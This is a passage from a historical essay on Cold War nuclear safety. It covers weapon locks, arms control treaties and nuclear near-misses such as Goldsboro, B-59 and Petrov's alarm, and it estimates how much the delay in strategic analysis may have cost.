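This stays above 5 per cent as long as p is less than about 3/n. Suppose (the figure is invented) that bombers had made 5,000 flights with nuclear weapons and no weapon had exploded. By the usual statistical standard, that record could not rule out a risk of 1 in 1,700 per flight. If the Air Force planned another 5,000 flights every year, the same record could not rule out an average of three explosions a year. Nobody believed the risk was that high, but they had to base that belief on examining the weapons and the procedures, because the safe record was too short to support it. In the late 1950s the number of weapons was growing fast, and more of them were going to bombers on alert.

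In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, Iklé (1958) proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of sensors that keep a weapon from firing until it has gone through the physical conditions of real use, such as the acceleration of a launch. In *Nuclear Explosion*, a first-person account of the RAND work, Iklé recalls that before 1957 a lone airman might sometimes have had access to a bomb. He had recommended that nobody handle one alone, and General Curtis LeMay, the former head of SAC, who was not known for caution, supported him.

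Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, were already working on sensors of this kind. They called the sensors "goofproofers", which irritated the Air Force. Officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to a history by the Sandia engineer William Stevens, published by the National Security Archive (2022). Sandia produced a general report on weapon safety in 1959 and a second in October 1961. The second recommended that no single person have access to a weapon and that coded controls prevent unauthorised use. Iklé's study was one of several efforts, though it was probably the first to propose a lock inside the weapon.

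### From an order to a locked weapon

The locks won political support because officials worried about allies. Under NATO arrangements, aircraft and missiles of countries such as West Germany, Italy and Turkey were kept ready with American nuclear weapons, which American guards were supposed to control. In December 1960, members of the congressional committee on atomic energy toured the bases and found that control very weak. Kennedy read their report soon after taking office and stopped sending weapons to the allies until there was a plan for locks. In documents published by the National Security Archive, officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon and that a "psychotic" might try to fire one. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, gives control over allies as the original motive.

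The Joint Chiefs of Staff were unenthusiastic about the locks. They argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first. A lock does add a possible point of failure, because the surviving forces need the code as well as the order. Getting the order to them was already one of the six tasks on Wohlstetter's list.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had been on the staff of the American delegation at Geneva in 1958. On 29 May 1962 he sent the president a memorandum listing four things that locks might do, each technically harder than the one before. They might stop a mentally ill individual from using a weapon, satisfy the legal and political need for American control, prevent units from using weapons without orders in a crisis or battle, or make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. Wiesner thought existing measures had at least partly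 met the first aim. The last could not be fully achieved unless the weapon destroyed itself when tampered with. The available equipment had shortcomings but was good enough for a crash programme.

Wiesner offered five options for which weapons to lock. The narrowest would cost about $3 million and cover missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft that were on alert. The widest would cost about $23 million and cover every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, including those of American units. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records that Kennedy chose the widest on 6 June. Wiesner answered the complaint about readiness by noting that commanders could, if they had to, give the combinations to the American custodian in the field, which would restore the previous arrangement. That was also a weakness, because the locks could not stop anyone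 who had the combinations.

Wiesner estimated that installation would finish in August 1964. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority. Even so, in July 1964 the Department of Defense (1964) was still circulating a schedule of requirements that ran to 1966. The locks were only ordered in 1962, although the encyclopedia article *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* gives that as the year most American weapons were fitted with them.

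Weapons outside Europe got locks much later. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for the long-range missiles in the United States until officials had studied whether they were feasible. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, found that many shorter-range weapons still had no locks, and fitting them took about two more years. The Navy was last, in 1996 or 1997. It had a better reason for the delay than the other services, because a submarine in hiding may be out of contact when the order to launch comes.

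Installing a device did not guarantee that anyone used it properly. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, has claimed that SAC set the codes needed to launch those missiles to all zeros and left them that way until 1977, so that nobody would lack the code in a war. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a missile. That doesn't quite contradict Blair, because no Minuteman has ever been fired in war.

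Other safety improvements went just as slowly. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be modified or retired. Stevens recorded that the official response was "mostly delaying actions". Bombers on peacetime alert could carry one doubtful weapon, the short-range attack missile, until 1990, when the defence secretary banned the practice after a senator and the *Washington Post* had taken an interest.

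### Why the agreements came when they did

The table gives the three dates for the locks and for each of the four best-known agreements of the period. The dates in the first two columns are approximate, because people often discuss an idea before anyone publishes it.

| Measure | First statement | Worked-out analysis | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive action links | 1958, Iklé's study | 1959–61, work at Sandia | Ordered for Europe in 1962; Navy finished in 1996 or 1997 |
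| Hotline | By 1960 | 1962, American proposals at Geneva | 1963 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1954, India's proposal | 1958, experts' study of detection | 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958, Ireland's proposal | 1965–67, American and Soviet drafts | Signed 1968, in force 1970 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | About 1960, implied by Schelling's argument | 1964, Ruina and Gell-Mann | 1972 |

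The hotline needed the least theory. In 1960 the editor of *Parade*, an American Sunday magazine, campaigned for a direct link between Washington and Moscow, and Szilard put the idea to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, in New York. Little happened until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when important messages took hours to arrive. The crisis prompted the two governments to sign an agreement the following June, and the link, a teleprinter line, opened on 30 August 1963, less than a year after the crisis.

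The test ban took longer because people disagreed about how to verify compliance. The demand for a ban began in March 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to testing a month later. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both alliances met in Geneva and designed a network of about 170 land stations to detect explosions. Underground tests remained a problem because small ones could be mistaken for earthquakes. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept three. The treaty they signed that August avoided the problem by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them without inspecting the other's territory.

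The 1963 test ban treaty owed more to political change than to better verification. President Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and Khrushchev had refused it. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, traces the treaty to the dispute over Germany. Moscow feared a West German bomb and put pressure on West Berlin partly to express that fear. After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev gave up confrontation. A test ban made it much harder for any non-nuclear country that signed to develop a weapon, and West Germany signed. In return, the understanding was that Moscow would leave West Berlin alone.

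Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Senate that the treaty could increase the American lead, since the United States was better at testing underground. American officials did not present it as a step towards equal vulnerability. Péczeli remarks that great powers have often used arms control to codify their advantages, and this is a fairly clear example.

Fear of new nuclear powers explains even more of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ireland had proposed limits on the spread of the bomb in 1958, and the United Nations had endorsed the idea in 1961. Then China tested a bomb in October 1964, although the CIA thought the country was close to "bare subsistence". An American committee warned that if India and Egypt followed, nobody could expect Germany to hold back. The main obstacle to a treaty was a plan for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several countries.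 The plan was meant to satisfy the West Germans, but Moscow opposed it. In late 1966 Washington quietly dropped the plan, and Moscow accepted a role for West Germany in NATO's nuclear planning. The Soviets also stopped asking for a ban on American bombs on allied aircraft, so the arrangement that had prompted the locks survived.

However much the superpowers disagreed about strategy, they both wanted to remain superpowers. Bull observed at the time that such agreements reduced the danger of nuclear war, but in a way that preserved "the existing distribution of power". Other countries saw this too. India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa refused to sign, and France and China stayed out for decades.

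Theory mattered most in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. If one country could protect its cities, its rival could no longer count on retaliating. A first strike would become more attractive, because the defences would have to stop only the few missiles that survived it. The rival would also build more missiles to get through. Jack Ruina, an engineer who had run the Pentagon's research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann made the case for limiting defences at an international meeting of scientists in 1964. But a weapon that can only shoot down missiles ordinarily seems harmless, and in June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was indignant when McNamara asked him to limit his defences. In 1972 the two governments agreed to a limit of two defended sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site.

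It is hard to see why anyone would have written such a treaty without the theory. But the theory was available in the mid-1960s, so it does not explain why the treaty came in 1972. By then the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, so a freeze no longer meant accepting inferiority. Both sides had satellites that could count launchers and large radars, which ended the old quarrel about inspectors, and the treaty forbade interfering with the satellites. Missile defences were also expensive and unlikely to work well, so neither side was giving up much. Cameron adds that both governments faced restless allies and publics tired of paying for the Cold War.

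### Schelling's complaint

In the winter of 1985 Schelling argued in *Foreign Affairs* that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since 1972. The agreements of that year had come close to what he wanted. One limited missile defences, and the other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of missile launchers on land and in submarines. Negotiators then argued about how many weapons each side had and neglected the features that make a first strike tempting, such as accuracy, speed, readiness and the number of warheads available for each target.

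Cameron thinks that Schelling misjudged what the governments wanted. On this account, they wanted to avoid war by managing particular political dangers, and stability in Schelling's sense was at most part of that. The United States had promised to defend its allies with nuclear weapons, and it kept improving those weapons to make the promise believable. This also helped persuade the allies not to build their own. The same improvements won over sceptics in Washington who feared that the treaties would weaken the country. If that is right, the new technology that alarmed Schelling was part of what it took to reach the agreements he admired.

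The dates give Cameron some support. In 1970, two years before the Interim Agreement, the United States began deploying missiles that could each carry three warheads to separate targets. The agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so a country could comply and still triple the number of targets its missiles could hit.

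## Would earlier analysis have prevented the near-misses?

No nuclear war broke out before the theory was developed, so anyone who thinks the delay was dangerous has to rely on near-misses, events that could plausibly have led to a nuclear detonation or a nuclear war but did not. Slow thinking is to blame for a near-miss only if earlier analysis would have changed what happened.

Researchers have used different criteria to list these events. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the London institute Chatham House, describe 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which they think misjudgment or misperception nearly led somebody to use nuclear weapons. They used declassified documents, testimonies and interviews, and left out accidents with the weapons themselves. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, list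 60 incidents, including the Second World War, and sort them into 14 ways a nuclear war could start. Six begin with a real war or crisis, and eight with a government wrongly believing that another has attacked it. They don't judge how close any incident came to nuclear war, because experts disagree. Bennett counts 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or may have considered it, and 13 close calls with an accidental or unauthorised detonation. These lists are weighted towards the United States, which releases more of its documents than other nuclear powers.

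The dates of the near-misses fit poorly with the argument that earlier analysis would have prevented them. All 13 of the Chatham House cases happened after 1961, by which time strategists had finished most of the main analysis, and nine happened after the treaties of 1972. The table briefly answers the question for ten well-known events, including two from before 1962.

| Event | Had anyone identified the danger? | Did anyone know a remedy? | Would earlier analysis have prevented it? |
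|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar alarm, 1960 | In general terms | Yes | Unlikely |
| Goldsboro bomber crash, 1961 | Yes | Partly | Possibly |
| Submarine B-59, 1962 | In general terms | Partly | Unlikely |
| Stray U-2, 1962 | In general terms | Yes | Unlikely |
| Slow messages over Cuba, 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if governments had acted on it |
| NORAD training tape, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No |
| NORAD computer chip, 1980 | Yes | Yes | No |
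| Petrov's alarm, 1983 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Yes | Partly | No |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Yes | Yes, and Norway used it | No |

### The moon and the B-52

On 5 October 1960 a new radar at Thule in Greenland, in service for less than a week, picked up what looked like a large Soviet missile attack. Its computer rated the attack as 99.9 per cent certain. Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, doubted it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the United Nations. The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. Its designers expected targets within about 3,000 miles and had not programmed the computer to discard echoes from the moon, 240,000 miles away.

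US Army engineers had bounced a radar signal off the moon in 1946, so the physics was already known. Schelling had also shown in 1958 how a false alarm could start a war. But his model treats false alarms as a rate, so an engineer in Greenland couldn't have used it to predict what would cause the next one, though more testing might have revealed the cause.

One piece of strategic analysis did arrive in time to make such alarms less dangerous. RAND had advised SAC to separate evacuating its bombers from ordering them to attack. By 1960 the bombers had to turn back at a set point unless they received a further order, so a false alarm could have put them in the air without sending them to attack.

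Goldsboro better supports the view that earlier analysis would have helped. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each with roughly 250 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. One came down on its parachute and went through most of the steps of arming itself, as it would have over a target. Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood in the way of a catastrophe. The crew had to set that switch to arm the bomb, and they hadn't. The switch arguably did its job as a safety device, but Jones thought a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have bypassed it.

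The military committee of 1957, Iklé and Sandia had all warned about accidents with such weapons. The sensors they favoured would not have helped much here, because a bomb that falls out of a broken aircraft goes through many of the same physical conditions as one dropped on purpose. Sandia later developed a better design, which keeps the firing circuit isolated until it receives a unique signal and includes parts that fail early in a fire. The first weapon with this design entered service in 1977, and an earlier start might have brought that date forward.

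Another remedy, which needed no engineering, was to stop flying hydrogen bombs in peacetime. SAC flew them so that an enemy couldn't destroy all its bombers on the ground, which was the danger RAND had measured. A better understanding of surprise attack had therefore helped to create the conditions for this accident. SAC continued the flights until January 1968, when another B-52 crashed near Thule with four bombs aboard.

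### Cuba in October 1962

The Soviet Union sent four submarines towards Cuba carrying nuclear torpedoes (three each according to Lewis and colleagues, one each in most other accounts). American ships dropped practice depth charges to make one of them, B-59, surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and thought war might already have started. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalled him shouting that they would blast the Americans and die doing it. On the other three submarines, the captain and the political officer could together decide to fire. On B-59 a third officer, Vasili Arkhipov, also had to agree, and he persuaded Savitsky to wait for orders.

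In the dramatic version, which relies heavily on Orlov's memory, Savitsky ordered the crew to ready the torpedo and Arkhipov refused to let him fire it. Baum and colleagues also give a version from the historian Svetlana Savranskaya, in which Arkhipov calmed an angry captain who never came close to firing. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov himself said the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired near it. Even an order to prepare a torpedo is weak evidence that a captain intended to fire it. The captain of B-130 gave one mainly because he feared that his political officer would report him for reluctance.

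In 1960 Schelling had warned that an officer's mistake could start a war that no government had decided to fight. As a precaution, Washington told Moscow beforehand that it would use practice depth charges, but nobody passed this on to the submarines. The Americans did not know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, so more theory from RAND would not have told them how careful to be. A lock on the torpedo might have helped, but locks were new in 1962, and US Navy submarines went without them until the 1990s.

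On 27 October Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 spy plane to the North Pole to collect radioactive air from a Soviet test. The northern lights made it hard to steer by the stars, and he strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased him for 300 miles. The two American F-102s sent to escort him home carried nuclear missiles instead of their usual ones because forces in Alaska were on a raised alert. Each F-102 had a single pilot, and in practice only his discipline kept him from firing. The next day Khrushchev asked Kennedy whether Soviet forces could not easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

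The remedy was to cancel a routine flight. That required somebody whose job was to list everything the armed forces were doing near the Soviet Union that week and consider how it would look from Moscow, but it didn't require game theory. Nobody did this for SAC's missile tests either. On 26 October, SAC fired a test missile on schedule from a California base where it had just put nuclear warheads on other missiles.

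Slow communication fits the argument about delay best. The hotline was cheap, and people had proposed it by 1960. It would probably have made the bargaining safer, but it would not have helped much with the submarine or with Maultsby's U-2 flight. McNamara did not learn that the U-2 was missing until about 100 minutes after it had crossed the Soviet border, so Kennedy could not have warned Khrushchev about it before then.

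The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, acted on the right idea without a formal theory. He observed that mobilisation had sometimes caused war, and he refused to send Britain's bombers to their dispersal bases because that might alarm Moscow. Yet bomber crews remember sitting in their cockpits at five minutes' readiness that afternoon, and Lewis and colleagues could not establish why.

The larger danger came from deliberate choices. Kennedy chose a confrontation even though he thought the chance of war was at least one in three. In *The Danger of False Peril* (2016), Stigler finds this sobering whether or not Kennedy's estimate was too pessimistic. Kennedy and his officials had read Schelling and knew that a crisis could get out of control, but they went ahead because they thought leaving the missiles in Cuba would be worse.

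### False alarms after the theory was mature

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had fed a training scenario into the live system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though he was not aboard. Within minutes radars and satellites showed that there was no attack. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Carter to ask what kind of mechanism allowed such incidents.

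On 3 June 1980 the screens at SAC again showed incoming missiles, first a few and then many. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip began turning some of the zeros into twos. It happened again three days later, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews started their engines.

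In a famous story about one of these alarms, William Odom telephoned his boss, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, in the middle of the night to say that Soviet missiles were coming. Brzezinski was about to wake Carter when another call cancelled the alarm. Unredacted (2012), a blog on declassified documents, quotes the former CIA director Robert Gates, who put the first report at about 250 missiles. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Lewis and colleagues date it to June 1980. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a website that reconstructed the June alarms from the released documents, also found differences between the official accounts. Historians still disagree about basic facts in one of the best-documented near-misses, so it is not surprising that the facts of B-59 are harder to establish.

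More strategic theory would not have prevented NORAD's false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980. The first happened when a training tape was loaded into a live warning computer, a mistake that was easy to foresee. The second came from a faulty chip that corrupted data, and computer engineers had published codes for detecting such errors three decades earlier, in 1950.

A series of checks stopped these alarms. American officers first held a missile display conference, then a threat assessment conference, and only then a missile attack conference, which would bring in the president. Officers held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year between 1977 and 1983, according to figures collected in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). Few led to a threat assessment conference. One was held in March 1980, when the projected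 path of a Soviet test missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). No known false alarm led to a missile attack conference.

Barrett and colleagues write the yearly rate of war by mistake as

rate = A × P₁ × P₂ × P₃,

where A is the number of alarms a year and the three probabilities are the chances that an alarm gets from the first conference to the second, from the second to the third, and from there to a launch. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that there are 150 alarms a year and each chance is 1 in 100. A mistaken war then happens about once in 6,700 years. If a crisis makes everyone readier to believe the screens and raises each chance to 1 in 20, the rate goes up 125 times, to about once in 53 years. So an alarm in a quiet November is much less dangerous than the same alarm in October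 1962.

The Soviet alarm of September 1983 came at a tense time. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and new American missiles were due in West Germany in November. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering another man's shift at the satellite warning centre when the system reported five missiles coming from the United States. The rules required him to pass the warning to his superiors at once. Instead, he correctly told them that it was a false alarm. Reflected sunlight had triggered the satellite's launch warning.

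Petrov concluded that the alarm was false because the system could not pick out the missiles' trails and because a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The second reason came from strategic analysis, which Soviet officers had learned as doctrine, so existing understanding helped someone make the right decision. Lewis and colleagues accept that someone higher up could also have reached the same conclusion, and Soviet ground radars would have detected nothing.

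### Able Archer and the Norwegian rocket

NATO held the exercise Able Archer from 7 to 11 November 1983 to practise procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence was already running an operation, RYAN, to watch for signs of a surprise attack, and Soviet planners had long worried that NATO might use an exercise as cover for one. This exercise included new message formats and radio silences. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, thought it looked too realistic, and the exercise's planners took Reagan out of it. Some Soviet forces went on alert. The alarming interpretation is that Moscow thought NATO might be about to attack.

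Simon Miles disputes this in "The War Scare That Wasn't" (2020), a study based on archives from the former Soviet bloc. Soviet and East European intelligence knew Able Archer was a regular exercise and monitored it as one. RYAN was then more a plan than a working system. Miles found no sign that the leaders in Moscow expected an attack that week, and argues that later writers based the story of a scare on a few sources, above all the British agent Oleg Gordievsky. Since then, the State Department has published American documents from the 1980s reporting that some Soviet aircraft in East Germany were on alert with nuclear bombs. The reported alert is a good reason to think the exercise carried some risk, but it doesn't refute Miles on what the leaders believed, because commanders can order precautions against an attack they think unlikely.

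Whichever reading is right, ignorance was not the problem. Since the 1958 Geneva conference, diplomats had been discussing how to reduce both the risk and the fear of surprise attack. In 1975 the European governments, the United States and Canada agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops. That rule did not cover Able Archer, which was a headquarters exercise, but McFarlane saw the danger and reduced it.

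On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but on radar it looked like a missile from an American submarine. Even a single missile could be a serious threat, since an explosion high in the atmosphere might blind the radars before the main attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a launch. Baum and colleagues write that Russia nearly launched, though other specialists doubt that Yeltsin ever came close to ordering it. Relations with Washington were good, and within minutes the rocket was clearly heading away from Russia.

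Norway had given notice weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crew, just as the American notice about practice depth charges never reached the submarine B-59 in 1962. Chatham House uses the case to show the importance of sharing information, but sharing it was not enough here.

### Sagan's explanation

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan offered an explanation for such repetitions that has little to do with strategy. He tested two theories about dangerous technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and where one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Other scholars, who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, thought that backups, training and learning from mistakes could make such systems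 very safe. Sagan expected the good record of the American nuclear forces to support this second theory, but after going through the archives he sided with Perrow.

One of his examples comes from the night of 25 October 1962. A guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, and it set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

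Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Tampa, Florida. They were running a test tape of such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Seventeen years later, a training scenario caused the NORAD alarm. NORAD built a separate site for testing, away from the live computers, only after that alarm.

Sagan also found that safety measures could create new dangers. The B-52 that crashed near Thule in 1968 had been circling to monitor the radar station. If the station went silent, the crew could tell SAC whether an attack or a broken cable had caused the silence. But if the plane had hit the station and one of its bombs had exploded, SAC would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber at once, which would have looked very much like the start of a war.

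Organisations also learned less than they could have. Officers whose careers depended on a clean record had reasons to keep mistakes quiet or blame the operator, and better theory does not remove those reasons.

Optimists can reply that none of these events led to an accidental detonation or a war. Sagan's argument also doesn't predict how often accidents should happen, so a long safe period does not refute it. But it fits the details of these events much better than the argument that strategic ideas were missing. It also suggests another way in which understanding may have come too late. If the useful knowledge was about organisations, it was not worked out until 1984 and 1993, after most of the near-misses. Iklé's team at RAND had started on it in 1958, but few strategists followed. This is a stronger argument for a lag than the late arrival of deterrence theory, though it is far from certain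 that SAC's commanders would have listened to earlier warnings.

### Were these events really close?

In *"On The Brink"—Really?* (2017), the French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviewed 25 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents since 1948 and concluded that none came close to nuclear war. In the crises, leaders were cautious because they feared the weapons. In the technical incidents, people caught the error well before anyone with the authority to launch considered it. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is nearly as sceptical, but makes an exception for the Cuban Missile Crisis, arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war.

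Counting near-misses can't settle this, because a run of them without a war proves as little as a run of bomber flights without an explosion. By the same statistical standard, and if the events were independent, the 13 Chatham House cases are consistent with a chance of up to about 21 per cent that each would end in war. For the 59 incidents that Baum and colleagues list besides the Second World War, the limit is about 5 per cent. Both records are compatible with a terrifying risk and with no risk at all. Resolving the disagreement therefore depends on reading each case closely, which is why the doubts about B-59 and Able Archer matter so much.

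Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House report, thinks scholars have been too quick to credit good management. In "The Unbearable Lightness of Luck" (2017), he argues that some of these events ended well for reasons unrelated to anyone's control over the weapons, or because somebody disobeyed. Tertrais might answer that Arkhipov's good sense was prudence, not luck. But B-59 was the only one of the four submarines on which a third officer had to agree, and Petrov was not supposed to be on duty that night. Chance put both men in a position to use their judgment. How much this matters depends on what their replacements would have done, which nobody knows.

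There is a further difficulty with learning from survival. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study it, so any historian who looks back will find a past without one, however great the risk was. Baum and colleagues conclude that the true risk is probably higher than the historical frequency suggests. The size of the effect depends on how destructive the war would have been. Let q be the chance of no war, and s the number of historians after a war as a fraction of the number there would otherwise have been. If one pictures many possible histories, the share of historians who look back on peace is

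q / (q + (1 − q)s).

If peace and war were equally likely, and war would have left a fifth as many historians, then 83 per cent of historians across all the possible histories would look back on peace, although only half of those histories were peaceful. A war in the early 1950s would have left most of the world's historians alive, so this bias would have been small. By the 1980s it could have been large. So peace during the years before the theory was developed is fairly good evidence that the yearly risk was not enormous then.

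### What delay might have cost

One can put a price on delay if one is willing to assume some numbers. Suppose that the risk of nuclear war was 1 per cent a year for the 18 years between Hiroshima and the hotline. The chance of at least one war in that time is

1 − 0.99^18 = 16.5%.

If better analysis had halved the yearly risk from the start, the chance would have been

1 − 0.995^18 = 8.6%.

On these assumptions, the delay added nearly 8 percentage points to the risk. With hundreds of millions of lives at stake, that is an enormous increase, even though the world happened to avoid nuclear war. A halving that came nine years late would have left the chance at 12.7 per cent.

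The 1 per cent is a guess, but a plausible one. In *What Are the Odds?* (2013), Lundgren estimated the chance of a nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50 per cent, or slightly over 1 per cent a year. *The Missiles of 1962*, a chapter on the Cuban crisis, cites a yearly figure of 0.35 per cent. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, considered only wars that grow out of a crisis like Cuba. According to Baum and colleagues, he took a rate of 0.06 triggering events a year from history and gave each a one in three chance of becoming a full crisis. He then assigned a chance of 10 to 50 per cent to each of two further steps, the first use of a nuclear weapon and all-out war. Multiplying these gives between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year. The top of that range is 25 times the bottom because there is no history from which to estimate the last two steps.

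The halving is much harder to defend than the 1 per cent, because it assumes that governments would have acted on the analysis at once and that the analysis could have removed half the risk. The table shows the chance of war over 18 years for smaller improvements.

| Cut in yearly risk, from the start | If the risk was 1% a year | If it was 0.35% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 6.1% |
| A tenth | 15.0% | 5.5% |
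| A quarter | 12.7% | 4.6% |
| A half | 8.6% | 3.1% |

A tenth seems closer to what the individual cases support. Earlier analysis might have brought the hotline, safer bombs and better-protected bombers sooner, but it would not have kept the missiles out of Cuba or Maultsby out of Soviet airspace. If a tenth is right, the delay raised the chance of losing several large cities by about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Even the low end of that range would justify a great deal of spending on research, since RAND's whole budget was tiny compared with the expected damage.

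A constant yearly risk is also unrealistic. The Soviet Union had no bomb for the first four of these years, and much of the danger in the other fourteen may have fallen in the two weeks of the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962. If so, a safeguard introduced in 1955 would have helped little more than one introduced in September 1962, and one introduced in 1963 would have come too late for the most dangerous period.

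## Did governments follow the strategists, and were the strategists right?

Earlier analysis would have reduced the danger only if it had been sound and governments had used it. Through the 1950s, American nuclear policy differed greatly from what most civilian strategists recommended. Some of them joined the Pentagon in 1961, but their best-known proposal was official doctrine for only about two years. Some of their advice also increased the danger or the expense.

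### Massive retaliation

On 12 January 1954 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, told an audience in New York that the United States would depend less on local defences and more on "massive retaliatory power". Eisenhower wanted to save money, and nuclear weapons cost far less than the troops needed to defend every country bordering the communist world.

William Kaufmann, a political scientist who had learned about deterrence from Brodie at Yale, answered Dulles within the year. According to *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li, 2018), Kaufmann argued that the enemy must believe that the country making a threat can carry it out, that the damage would outweigh any gain, and that the country would act. Massive retaliation failed all three conditions in his view, and the last failure was the hardest to fix. The United States had just fought for three years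 in Korea without using nuclear weapons, so nobody would expect it to destroy Moscow over something smaller. In terms of Brodie's inequality, Dulles had made the attacker's loss enormous but left the chance of suffering it close to zero.

Kaufmann wanted stronger conventional forces for limited wars. He wrote that a hundred Korean Wars would still be cheaper than an exchange of hydrogen bombs, and he thought the country could afford three times its military budget. Brodie published much the same argument at about the same time. Two years later Brodie, who had forgotten Kaufmann's essay, accused him of plagiarism.

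So the strategists were hardly late with this criticism, but Eisenhower did not act on it. He had a better case than they usually acknowledged. Dulles soon explained that he did not intend to turn every local war into a world war, and that spring Eisenhower declined to rescue the French in Indochina with either nuclear weapons or American troops. The forces Kaufmann wanted would also have made it easier for the United States to enter such wars.

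### The first war plan

By 1960 many RAND analysts wanted a president to be able to attack military targets, spare the cities at first and keep weapons in reserve. The first unified American plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62), offered almost none of these options when it came into force in April 1961. Burr (2004), in *The Creation of SIOP-62*, describes it as essentially a massive nuclear strike. At full strength, 2,258 missiles and bombers would carry 3,423 weapons to 1,077 targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, according to figures quoted in *Wednesday, September 13, 1961, SIOP-62* (2011). Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) puts the estimated dead at 108 million Soviets, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational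 Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a military briefing given to Kennedy that September, described the plan as the "optimum employment" of American atomic forces.

Much of the excess came from asking for near certainty. If each weapon has a chance p of destroying its target, the chance that n of them will do so is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose one weapon has a 60 per cent chance of destroying its target (an invented figure). Two weapons give an 84 per cent chance and four give 97 per cent, so gaining the last 13 points takes twice as many weapons. Unredacted cites evidence from the historian David Rosenberg that the planners may have asked for as much as 97 per cent on the first 200 aiming points. The weapons were also large. The National Security Archive reports that planners assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a Russian city the size of Nagasaki, which one 20-kiloton bomb had devastated.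 Each weapon would destroy about two and a half times the area that the Nagasaki bomb did.

People other than civilian strategists also saw what was wrong with the plan. Navy leaders and George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, objected to it, and senior commanders called it a hazard to the United States as well as to the enemy. Eisenhower reportedly said that the plan frightened the devil out of him, but he left it to his successor, Kennedy. In July 1961 Kennedy heard a briefing on the results of a nuclear war, and it may have been then that he told his secretary of state, "And we call ourselves the human race." The remark appears in the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs*.

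### Kaufmann in the Pentagon

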